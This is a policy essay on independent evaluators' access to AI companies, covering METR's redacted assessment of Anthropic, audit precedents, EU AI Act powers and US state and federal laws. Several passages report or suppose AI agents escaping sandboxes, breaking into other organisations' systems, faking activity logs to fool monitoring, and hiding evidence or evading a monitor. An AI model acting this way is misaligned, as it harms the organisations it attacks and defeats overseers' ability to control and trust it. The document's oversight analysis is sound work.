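Anthropic's answer did not match all of its work with METR, a long-standing partner. On 20 October, METR published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report, under terms agreed before Anthropic announced deeper access for evaluators. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks. Even an unused veto can make an evaluator write more cautiously, which readers cannot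 easily detect.

METR has nevertheless published sharp criticism of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence. It also published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and explained the differences. Other evaluators could do the same so that readers can see what changed after the company read the draft.

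### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its results. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

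On 5 November, METR published its first major results under this arrangement, from a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for more than eleven weeks. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI.

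METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. METR measured how much faster Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025:

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
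| Alternative ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still share its main conclusions freely and tell readers whether they depended on redacted material. A table in the report lists what METR could not describe publicly, including estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

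Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment. If Anthropic has found ways to make AI speed up research, those methods are probably among its most valuable secrets. Publishing them might also help less careful developers move faster, which would harm the public as well as Anthropic.

An exception for anything useful to competitors would remove most of the evidence from a report like this one, because the best evidence of why research has sped up is often a description of how to speed it up. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings with the companies told Reuters that crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk.

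Anthropic also influenced the assessment by dropping, partway through, a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so there was no finding to redact. Readers know about the check only because METR disclosed it.

### Judging a conclusion when the evidence is hidden

On its own, the published evidence supports the claim that Anthropic is moving faster, but it supports "twice as fast" less firmly, because some reasonable analyses give much lower figures. Even this evidence depended on Anthropic's permission. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that scores from unreleased models make the acceleration much clearer than scores from public models alone.

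The company also had a preferred conclusion. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

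METR's finding was less favorable to Anthropic than the company's public statement, so the redactions probably did not make the verdict falsely reassuring. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

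It is harder to know what the redacted evidence would add. Mowshowitz reads the report as implying that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to make, which may be right. But METR cautions that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together, so readers can't assume it would prove METR's case.

Evaluators may also have conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its restraint is therefore weaker evidence that the redactions were reasonable than its conclusions about acceleration are evidence about Anthropic.

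An outsider who has read both the full and public versions of a report can sometimes vouch for the redactions. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) later reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 with access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In November, however, the cuts were to METR's own report, and readers had no similar second opinion on them.

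Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists don't have to trust the evaluators' judgment on difficult questions. Publication also makes it easier to notice a careless or overly friendly evaluator. And it lets companies learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. This benefit partly conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, because the same publication can help a competitor copy both a good monitoring system and a faster training method. Where possible, a rule on redactions should treat monitoring systems and training methods differently.

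### The audit of the Hawkei contract

In Australia, a company and a minister prevented an auditor from publishing his conclusion as well as his evidence. In 2015 the government agreed to buy 1,100 Hawkei light armoured vehicles from Thales Australia, part of a French defence group, in a A$1.3 billion contract. Grant Hehir, the national Auditor-General, examined whether the purchase was good value. Thales went to the Federal Court to keep parts of his draft out of the published report, and asked the Attorney-General, Christian Porter, to intervene.

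On 28 June 2018 Porter signed a certificate stating that publishing certain passages would be against the public interest. He said publication could harm security, defence or international relations, and would unfairly harm commercial interests. Australian law forbids the Auditor-General from publishing information covered by such a certificate, so Thales no longer needed a court ruling.

Hehir published the rest in September and said that, because of the omissions, he could not give a clear conclusion on the audit's objective. According to press reports based on Thales's court papers, the draft had found that Australia could have paid about half as much per vehicle by buying an American alternative. This was probably the most important omission.

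Two armoured vehicles can differ in protection, equipment and support costs, so a comparison in an official audit could have been misleading and lost Thales export orders. But Thales could have published a reply explaining why the comparison was wrong. Without the passage, taxpayers could not have judged the comparison or the reply.

Porter was also a poor choice of referee because he belonged to the government that had signed the contract. Australian law lets the Auditor-General give the complete report to the Prime Minister and other responsible ministers, but not to Parliament or its committees, even in confidence. Parliamentarians were therefore supposed to question ministers about the purchase without seeing the missing passages, which those ministers could read.

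An AI law could easily repeat this mistake. If a minister could remove passages from the institute's report, and the minister's department used the company's models, both the minister and the company might want to hide the same problem. The law should at least guarantee evaluators the freedom to publish their main conclusions, as METR had at Anthropic.

### How GAO keeps secrets and still reports

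Under GAO's access statute, its duty to keep agencies' records confidential does not authorise it to withhold information from Congress. When a report contains classified or other sensitive material, GAO can give the complete version to the committees entitled to see it and publish a second version without that material. In the public version, GAO states that it has left out information the agency considered sensitive, and usually describes the general subject of that information.

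Agencies can comment on a draft but cannot rewrite it. They normally have up to 30 days, and GAO may allow more only if an agency shows that it needs the time and that the extension is likely to make the report more accurate. GAO prints the agency's written comments. If they lead to a significant change in a finding or recommendation, the law requires GAO to disclose and explain it. An agency therefore loses nothing by having a mistake corrected, but it cannot get a true finding significantly softened without readers learning of the change.

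The main weakness is that the agency often decides what counts as classified or sensitive. GAO can challenge the decision, but it cannot publish a classified passage just because it disagrees. Congress can still act on the complete version, so the agency gains less from improper secrecy.

A company has more reason than an agency to worry about giving its secrets to legislators. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a member could read a training method aloud without facing the penalties that apply to GAO's staff. Giving the secrets to a regulator would be safer, because a law could impose those penalties on everyone there who reads the report.

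### Five ways to decide what comes out

The designs available to legislators give the final decision to different people:

| Design | Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company veto | The company | Secrets stay safe, so the company may share more | The company can block bad news |
| Company comment with reasons | The evaluator | The company can correct mistakes but not hide findings | A bad decision by the evaluator can expose a secret permanently |
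| Neutral decision-maker | A judge or independent panel | Neither side judges its own case | It takes time and technical knowledge |
| Full version for a regulator, summary for the public | The regulator, or a referee, settles the summary | Someone with power can act on all the evidence | The public has to trust the regulator |
| Required statement of removals | Depends on the design it accompanies | Readers know what evidence is missing | It does not restore the evidence |

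The case for a company veto is strongest when access is voluntary, because some companies would otherwise refuse to let evaluators in. That argument is much weaker once a law requires access. Comment with reasons works well for ordinary factual disputes. It is riskier for technical secrets, because an evaluator may not recognise which details would be valuable to a competitor, and publication cannot be undone. US law also treats trade secrets as a kind of property, so the company can object on legal as well as practical grounds.

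Giving a regulator the full version would have been especially useful in the Anthropic case. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorsed the idea, saying Congress should want to see the full report. If the law required the full version to go to a regulator automatically, no subpoena would be needed, and access would not depend on which party controlled a committee.

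The required statement puts little burden on the company, and every other design should include it. OpenAI, for example, let METR disclose significant omissions from the Hugging Face report. The evaluator should decide whether an omission is significant, since a company could call almost any cut minor. METR found that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret, so the regulator's copy should mark each one in place.

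Suppose the institute's report on the escaped agent contains three passages that the company wants removed. The first describes how the agent tried to hide the evidence of what it had done. The second describes the training exercise that taught it to get around restrictions, in enough detail for a competitor to copy the exercise. The third explains how it evaded a monitor that the company has not yet fixed.

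The company should have a short period, perhaps ten working days, to identify each passage it objects to and explain what harm publishing it would cause. The institute could accept the objection or send the passage to a neutral referee with technical advisers. Meanwhile, the institute should publish everything the company has not disputed and give the regulator the complete report at once, so that an argument over wording doesn't delay action on a dangerous model.

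The referee should let the institute publish the first passage, because it wouldn't give anyone a useful secret, even though it would damage the company's reputation. For the second, the public version could say that a faulty exercise had rewarded the agent for getting around restrictions, and leave out the design. The third could stay confidential until the company had repaired the monitor, but after a fixed date the company would have to ask the referee for more time. Otherwise, it could keep the passage secret indefinitely by leaving the monitor unrepaired. Security researchers already handle newly discovered software flaws in much the same way.

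## Access powers in European Union law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to AI companies whether or not they sell to a government. It lets the European Commission (the EU's executive) demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, order changes and impose fines. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

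The Commission could first use these powers on 2 August 2026. It acts through its AI Office, which has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that the powers will not cover models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027.

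### Requests for documents

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that the Act requires developers to draw up, and "any additional information that is necessary" for judging whether they comply (SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) reproduces the text). It can do so before anything has gone wrong. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request. At least a third of the panel's members must agree, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

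"Any additional information" could cover a great deal. The law firm Orrick (2024) notes that the Commission has a similar power in competition cases, where a request can extend to hundreds of thousands of documents, including every draft. An evaluator looking for abandoned safety tests would want the same. But the information must be necessary for checking compliance with the Act, so a company can object that the Act doesn't regulate the activity the information concerns.

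The Commission sets the deadline for each request and may extend it if the company gives good reasons. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing a request can by itself lead to a fine. An incomplete or misleading answer can also lead to a fine, which should make it riskier for a company to send only 700 of 1,000 requested transcripts.

Article 91 doesn't require companies to keep their logs, and it gives the Commission no express power to question staff. Both gaps matter after an incident. The Act also doesn't let the Commission search an AI company's offices, a power it has in competition cases.

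### Testing the model

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after a warning from the scientific panel. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the Board's approval.

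Article 92 lets the Commission request access through APIs (interfaces that let one program query another) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but it doesn't mention weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lists weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it is running. Access may include everything the company's own employees have. As written, this is at least as deep as the highest access level that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

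The regulation also addresses some practical problems evaluators have had. The Commission can set a minimum speed and volume of queries, so a company can't satisfy the demand with an interface that allows ten questions an hour. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. That would stop the company from training its model on the test questions, but it would remove a record that could help catch an evaluator stealing the model.

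The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Commission first judges what is appropriate, but companies can dispute that judgment. For example, if the AI Office wants to fine-tune an agent to find out whether it is hiding its hacking skills, the company might argue that querying the agent is enough. The regulation doesn't say whether evaluators may fine-tune a model or take away a copy of its weights. The Commission's demand will be easier to defend if it states exactly what the Commission wants to find out and why less access would not be enough.

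Access to a model under Article 92 also does not include records of its past activity. An evaluator could run the escaped agent again, but would need an Article 91 request to get last month's transcripts.

### Independent experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any model developer over at least the previous 12 months. This could cause difficulties for organisations such as METR, because the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models gained that experience through agreements with developers. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but a developer could object to it.

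The experts must keep the company's confidential information secret. The right of access belongs to the Commission, so experts cannot demand to continue if the Commission ends their appointment. The regulation also does not give experts a right to publish their findings.

### Corrective measures and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can demand that a company reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A company that denies access for the evaluation may be fined, but it also keeps the Commission from gathering the evidence it needs to order the company to reduce the risk.

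The Commission may not always have to wait, because the implementing regulation allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. A company might challenge such measures in court, because Article 93 doesn't mention them and an implementing regulation cannot give the Commission powers that the Act does not.

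Article 101 covers fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer had a turnover of €20 billion in the previous financial year and refuses to let the Commission test its model:

- 3% of €20 billion is €600 million.
- €600 million is more than €15 million, so the maximum fine is €600 million.

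For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so the actual fine could be much lower. Because the maximum depends on the previous year's turnover, it is a smaller share of current sales for a fast-growing company. If the developer's sales triple to €60 billion in the year of the decision, the €600 million maximum is 1% of that year's sales.

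### What a company can contest

A company can first object to the Commission itself, for example by questioning an expert's independence or asking for more time. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in up to 50 pages. The company can then see the evidence against it, though some may be open only to its outside lawyers and technical experts.

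Trade secrets are not a general ground for refusing the Commission access, but the Act requires the Commission and its experts to protect them. If a company wants to keep information out of documents that others will see, the Commission can require it to justify each claim of confidentiality, and may treat the information as not confidential if the company doesn't. Communications with outside lawyers may be better protected, as they are in competition cases.

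The company can also sue in the EU's General Court and appeal from there to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Suing doesn't suspend the Commission's decision unless the court orders a suspension.

A demand for access to a model is a formal decision, which the company can probably challenge straight away. The position is less clear for requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office titled its first ones "Simple request for information". In competition law, a company must answer a formal decision but can decline to answer a simple request without being fined. Article 101 makes no such distinction, but a company fined for ignoring a "simple" request would probably argue that the same distinction should apply.

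### The first four months

The AI Office sent those first requests on 24 August and didn't name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that not every developer received one, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. The questions covered security, how the companies monitor the use of their models, and external evaluation.

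The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a spokesperson warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

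Both companies replied. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. So in these cases it had not yet used its power to test a model, and neither company is known to have refused a request outright.

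The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act therefore does not cover them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

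The Commission has a reasonable argument, because Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would mean little if the duty covered no risks before release. But the exemption is clearly worded, and a court could reconcile the two by ruling that the duty begins only when the model goes on sale. The company's position is much weaker if the model that escaped was already on the market.

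If the companies are right, the Act has a serious gap for external evaluators. The AI Office could demand almost employee-level access to a model that millions of people already use, but might not be able to demand the logs of an unreleased agent that had broken into a hospital's network.

The Office's size is another limit. The Next Web reported that the Office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff. An open letter from three nonprofits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check what companies report, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

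### Negotiating for Mythos

The clearest dispute over access to a particular model began before the powers took effect. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding security vulnerabilities, and limited access to selected organisations. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wanted to test it. Anthropic offered ENISA access around the end of May, but the two sides still had to agree on terms. According to a source cited in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the terms had to guarantee "secure access".

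Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that a US government directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff abroad, from using Mythos 5 until 30 June. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing the model. ENISA could use it only for defensive purposes and did not get the newer version, 5.1.

OpenAI was much faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Next Web also reported that the Commission had not said whether political pressure or its new powers had helped it get access to Mythos. Anthropic might have agreed anyway, since it had made the offer months before the powers began.

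ENISA got both models by agreement. It could not have used Article 92, because that power belongs to the Commission. If the US issued a similar directive again, even the Commission might struggle to use that power. A company would have to choose between an EU fine and breaking US law, and it would probably obey the US government, which can prosecute its executives. An EU access right therefore works best against an American company when the US government doesn't object.

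### The Code of Practice and private evaluators

The strongest promises of access for private evaluators are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

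Under that chapter, companies should have qualified independent evaluators test each model with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip this step only if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searched early enough and found no suitable evaluator. Evaluators should get adequate time, for which the Code's suggested minimum is 20 working days. They should also get adequate access, including, "as appropriate", the model's activations, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards.

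After release, companies should give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, and should not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. A company may delay publication by at most 30 working days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would increase the risk. This publication rule is better than the ones in many evaluators' contracts. But it covers only findings from tests of a released model, so it wouldn't have helped METR publish Anthropic's internal data.

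The terms "adequate" and "as appropriate" give the company wide discretion. It can decide that a test for dangerous chemistry knowledge needs only outputs, and give the evaluator no activations. It also chooses the evaluators, and an organisation it rejects as unqualified has no right of appeal. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records that the AI Office has had to hold a workshop on what qualifications and independence should mean.

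The Act gives its access powers to the Commission, and the Code contains promises that companies make to show the Commission they are complying, so neither gives a private evaluator a direct right. If a company breaks a promise, an evaluator can complain to the AI Office, which may then investigate. But the evaluator has no right of its own to cite in a demand letter, and would struggle to sue over a promise in a voluntary code it isn't party to.

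### Researchers' access to platform data

The EU has gone further with online platforms. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives outside researchers two ways to get data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Researchers can request public data, such as posts and share counts, directly from the platform. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure and study risks that the law recognises. Both universities and nonprofits qualify.

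A researcher who wants non-public data applies to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its EU base. If the regulator approves the researcher and the project, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. When it does, it must suggest another way to provide the data or something equally useful. Researchers have been able to apply under detailed rules since October 2025.

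| | Public platform data | Non-public platform data | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the demand | The researcher | A regulator, for an approved researcher | The Commission |
| Who does the work | The researcher | The researcher | The AI Office or experts it appoints |
| What an outsider can do about a refusal | Sue, at least in Germany, or complain | Ask the regulator to act | Complain to the AI Office |

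On 5 December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, fining X €120 million for three breaches. One was restricting researchers' access to public data. X's terms banned researchers from collecting the data themselves, for example with automated tools, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two breaches concerned misleading account verification and a poor database of advertisements. X challenged the decision in the General Court in February 2026.

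The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023, so it took almost two years to reach a decision. That delay may be tolerable for a study of how platforms affect public debate in general, but a researcher studying an election would get the data long after the vote.

In Germany, the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International instead went to court to get public data from X for a study of the country's February 2025 election. On 6 February, less than three weeks before the vote, a Berlin court ordered X to provide the data. X contested the order, and in May the court rejected the request because it no longer considered the matter urgent. The group then sued for data about Hungary's April 2026 election. Berlin's higher regional court ruled in its favour in February 2026, about two months before the vote.

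Both cases depended partly on timing. The right let a small organisation get a court order within weeks, without waiting for the Commission, which is the main advantage that AI evaluators lack. But the first case shows how a company can benefit from delay even when researchers win at first.

The Digital Services Act also has stronger enforcement than the AI Act in one respect, because it lets the Commission impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. For a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, that would be about €2.7 million a day. Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has only fixed fines for developers of general-purpose models, so the fine doesn't automatically rise with each day a developer refuses access.

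### Why weights are harder to share than posts

The Digital Services Act lets researchers collect public posts, but a similar rule letting every qualified nonprofit download model weights would be reckless for the most capable models. If a researcher loses a file of public posts, the damage is usually limited, because anyone could already have read them. A stolen copy of the weights is far more dangerous, and nobody can take it back.

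The procedure for non-public platform data is a better model. A regulator would approve the evaluator, the question and the security arrangements. The company could object that handing over the weights was too dangerous, but it would have to offer an alternative, such as the remote access or secure room that evaluators already use. If it didn't have to offer one, it could use an exception for trade secrets to refuse almost any request for weights.

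Evaluators also need more than researchers do once they have access. They have to run the model, often on the company's computers and with help from its engineers, while a researcher can copy a set of posts and analyse it elsewhere.

Logs are closer to platform data than model weights are, because an approved evaluator could read them in a secure room without being able to run the model. Logs can contain private conversations, so the regulator would still have to check that the evaluator needs them and can protect them. A lawmaker who wanted to give private evaluators a direct right of access could reasonably start with the logs of serious incidents and leave access to weights with the regulator.

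## Access powers in United States AI law and bills

No AI law in force in the United States gives an external evaluator a right to see anything inside an AI company. California requires companies to publish some documents and report some incidents, and New York will require much the same from January 2027. From 2028, Illinois will require companies to open their records to an outside auditor. A bill in Congress would create a stronger right nationwide, but it would also stop states from creating their own.

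### California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face incident

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at an AI safety law, which would have required yearly outside audits of the leading AI companies. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, the next year. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 53 left out the audits.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also describe any role outsiders played in assessing its risks, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in an analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for these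 disclosures.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident, and the law adds one about deception:

- someone steals, modifies or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
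- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, but nobody died or was hurt. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

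KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives as another reason that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This is less certain, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. The state could therefore have argued that the incident was reportable, but it would also have had to show that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk.

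A report would not have helped evaluators much, because it would have gone to the state in confidence, and SB 53 gives neither the state office nor an outside evaluator a right to the logs behind it. The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only if the company has broken a duty in the law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies will report incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also make and enforce detailed rules. A dedicated regulator may ask better questions than an emergency office. But the Act does not require outside audits, and Wilson Sonsini notes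 that it expressly bars private lawsuits, so a nonprofit could not sue for records under the Act.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents they publish. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York has such a requirement.

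The Illinois auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework, so a company whose framework promises little could pass easily. The company must publish the auditor's report but may redact it. DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted version, so the state, like the public, could be limited to the redacted one.

Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the Act, so an auditor cannot sue under it if a company refuses access. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

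### Who would choose and pay auditors under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would create two kinds of outside reviewer. A compliance auditor would check every year whether a company follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. A licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, and would report at least every six months.

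| | Compliance auditor | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Company's revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Company's AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Who approves the reviewer | Nobody | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

The company would choose both the compliance auditor and the verifier. The bill lets it pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The bill leaves the equivalent rules for verifiers to regulations.

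Applicants for a verifier's licence would have to show independence "from the artificial intelligence industry", which may be difficult for an organisation whose clients are all AI companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, says there are roughly five frontier labs, so a verifier that upset one client could lose about a fifth of its possible market. The bill would not stop a company from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one.

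The Under Secretary could respond by ordering an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, or by revoking the licence of a verifier that missed serious problems. Lawsuits would be a weaker threat, because someone harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury and would have to prove willful misconduct.

The bill would take a while to produce any assessments. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 30 June to write the licensing rules. If the first verifier able to take on a client got its licence on 1 July, companies would have until 1 July 2028 to hire a verifier. Compliance audits would begin sooner, because companies would have to hire an auditor by 1 January 2028.

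### What auditors could see

A verifier would be entitled to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for its work. Access to personnel would allow interviews, and access to systems should allow a verifier to run the model, so this right is much broader than the access to books and papers that Congress gave GAO in 1921. The compliance auditor's right is similar.

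The bill also avoids the dispute that has held up the European Commission, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release. A company could not easily refuse to give a verifier the escaped agent's logs by arguing that the agent was still in testing.

The access clause does not name weights, logs or training data, but the bill's list of what states may no longer demand for audits of catastrophic risk includes "model weights, training data, source code, evaluation results". A company could argue that Congress would have named these items in the access clause if it had meant to cover them. The Justice Department used that reasoning against GAO over the New Hires database. The argument would be weaker here, since a model's weights are plainly part of a company's systems, but the drafters could remove it by using the same list in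 both clauses.

Companies could set security rules. They could ban a compliance auditor from taking notes and require the auditor to work on the company's premises. Rules for a verifier would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential information. Neither clause lets a company use trade secrecy as grounds for withholding a record altogether, which is a strength of the bill.

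Some of the weaknesses that hurt government auditors are still there:

- Access must be "timely", but the bill sets no number of days.
- Nobody has the job of deciding quickly whether a record is "reasonably necessary".
- The access right does not expressly override other secrecy laws, as the inspectors general's has since 2016.
- Companies must keep assessment reports and the material supporting them for five years, but they have no general duty to keep logs.

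The bill covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's threshold but not lower it. If companies learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the bill might not cover them.

### Refusals and penalties

A company that refused access could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each further day would count as a new violation. A year-long refusal could cost a company with $20 billion in annual revenue $365 million, or about 1.8% of that revenue. That is less than the EU's maximum of 3%, but the penalty would keep growing until the company complied. A court could also order the company to provide access.

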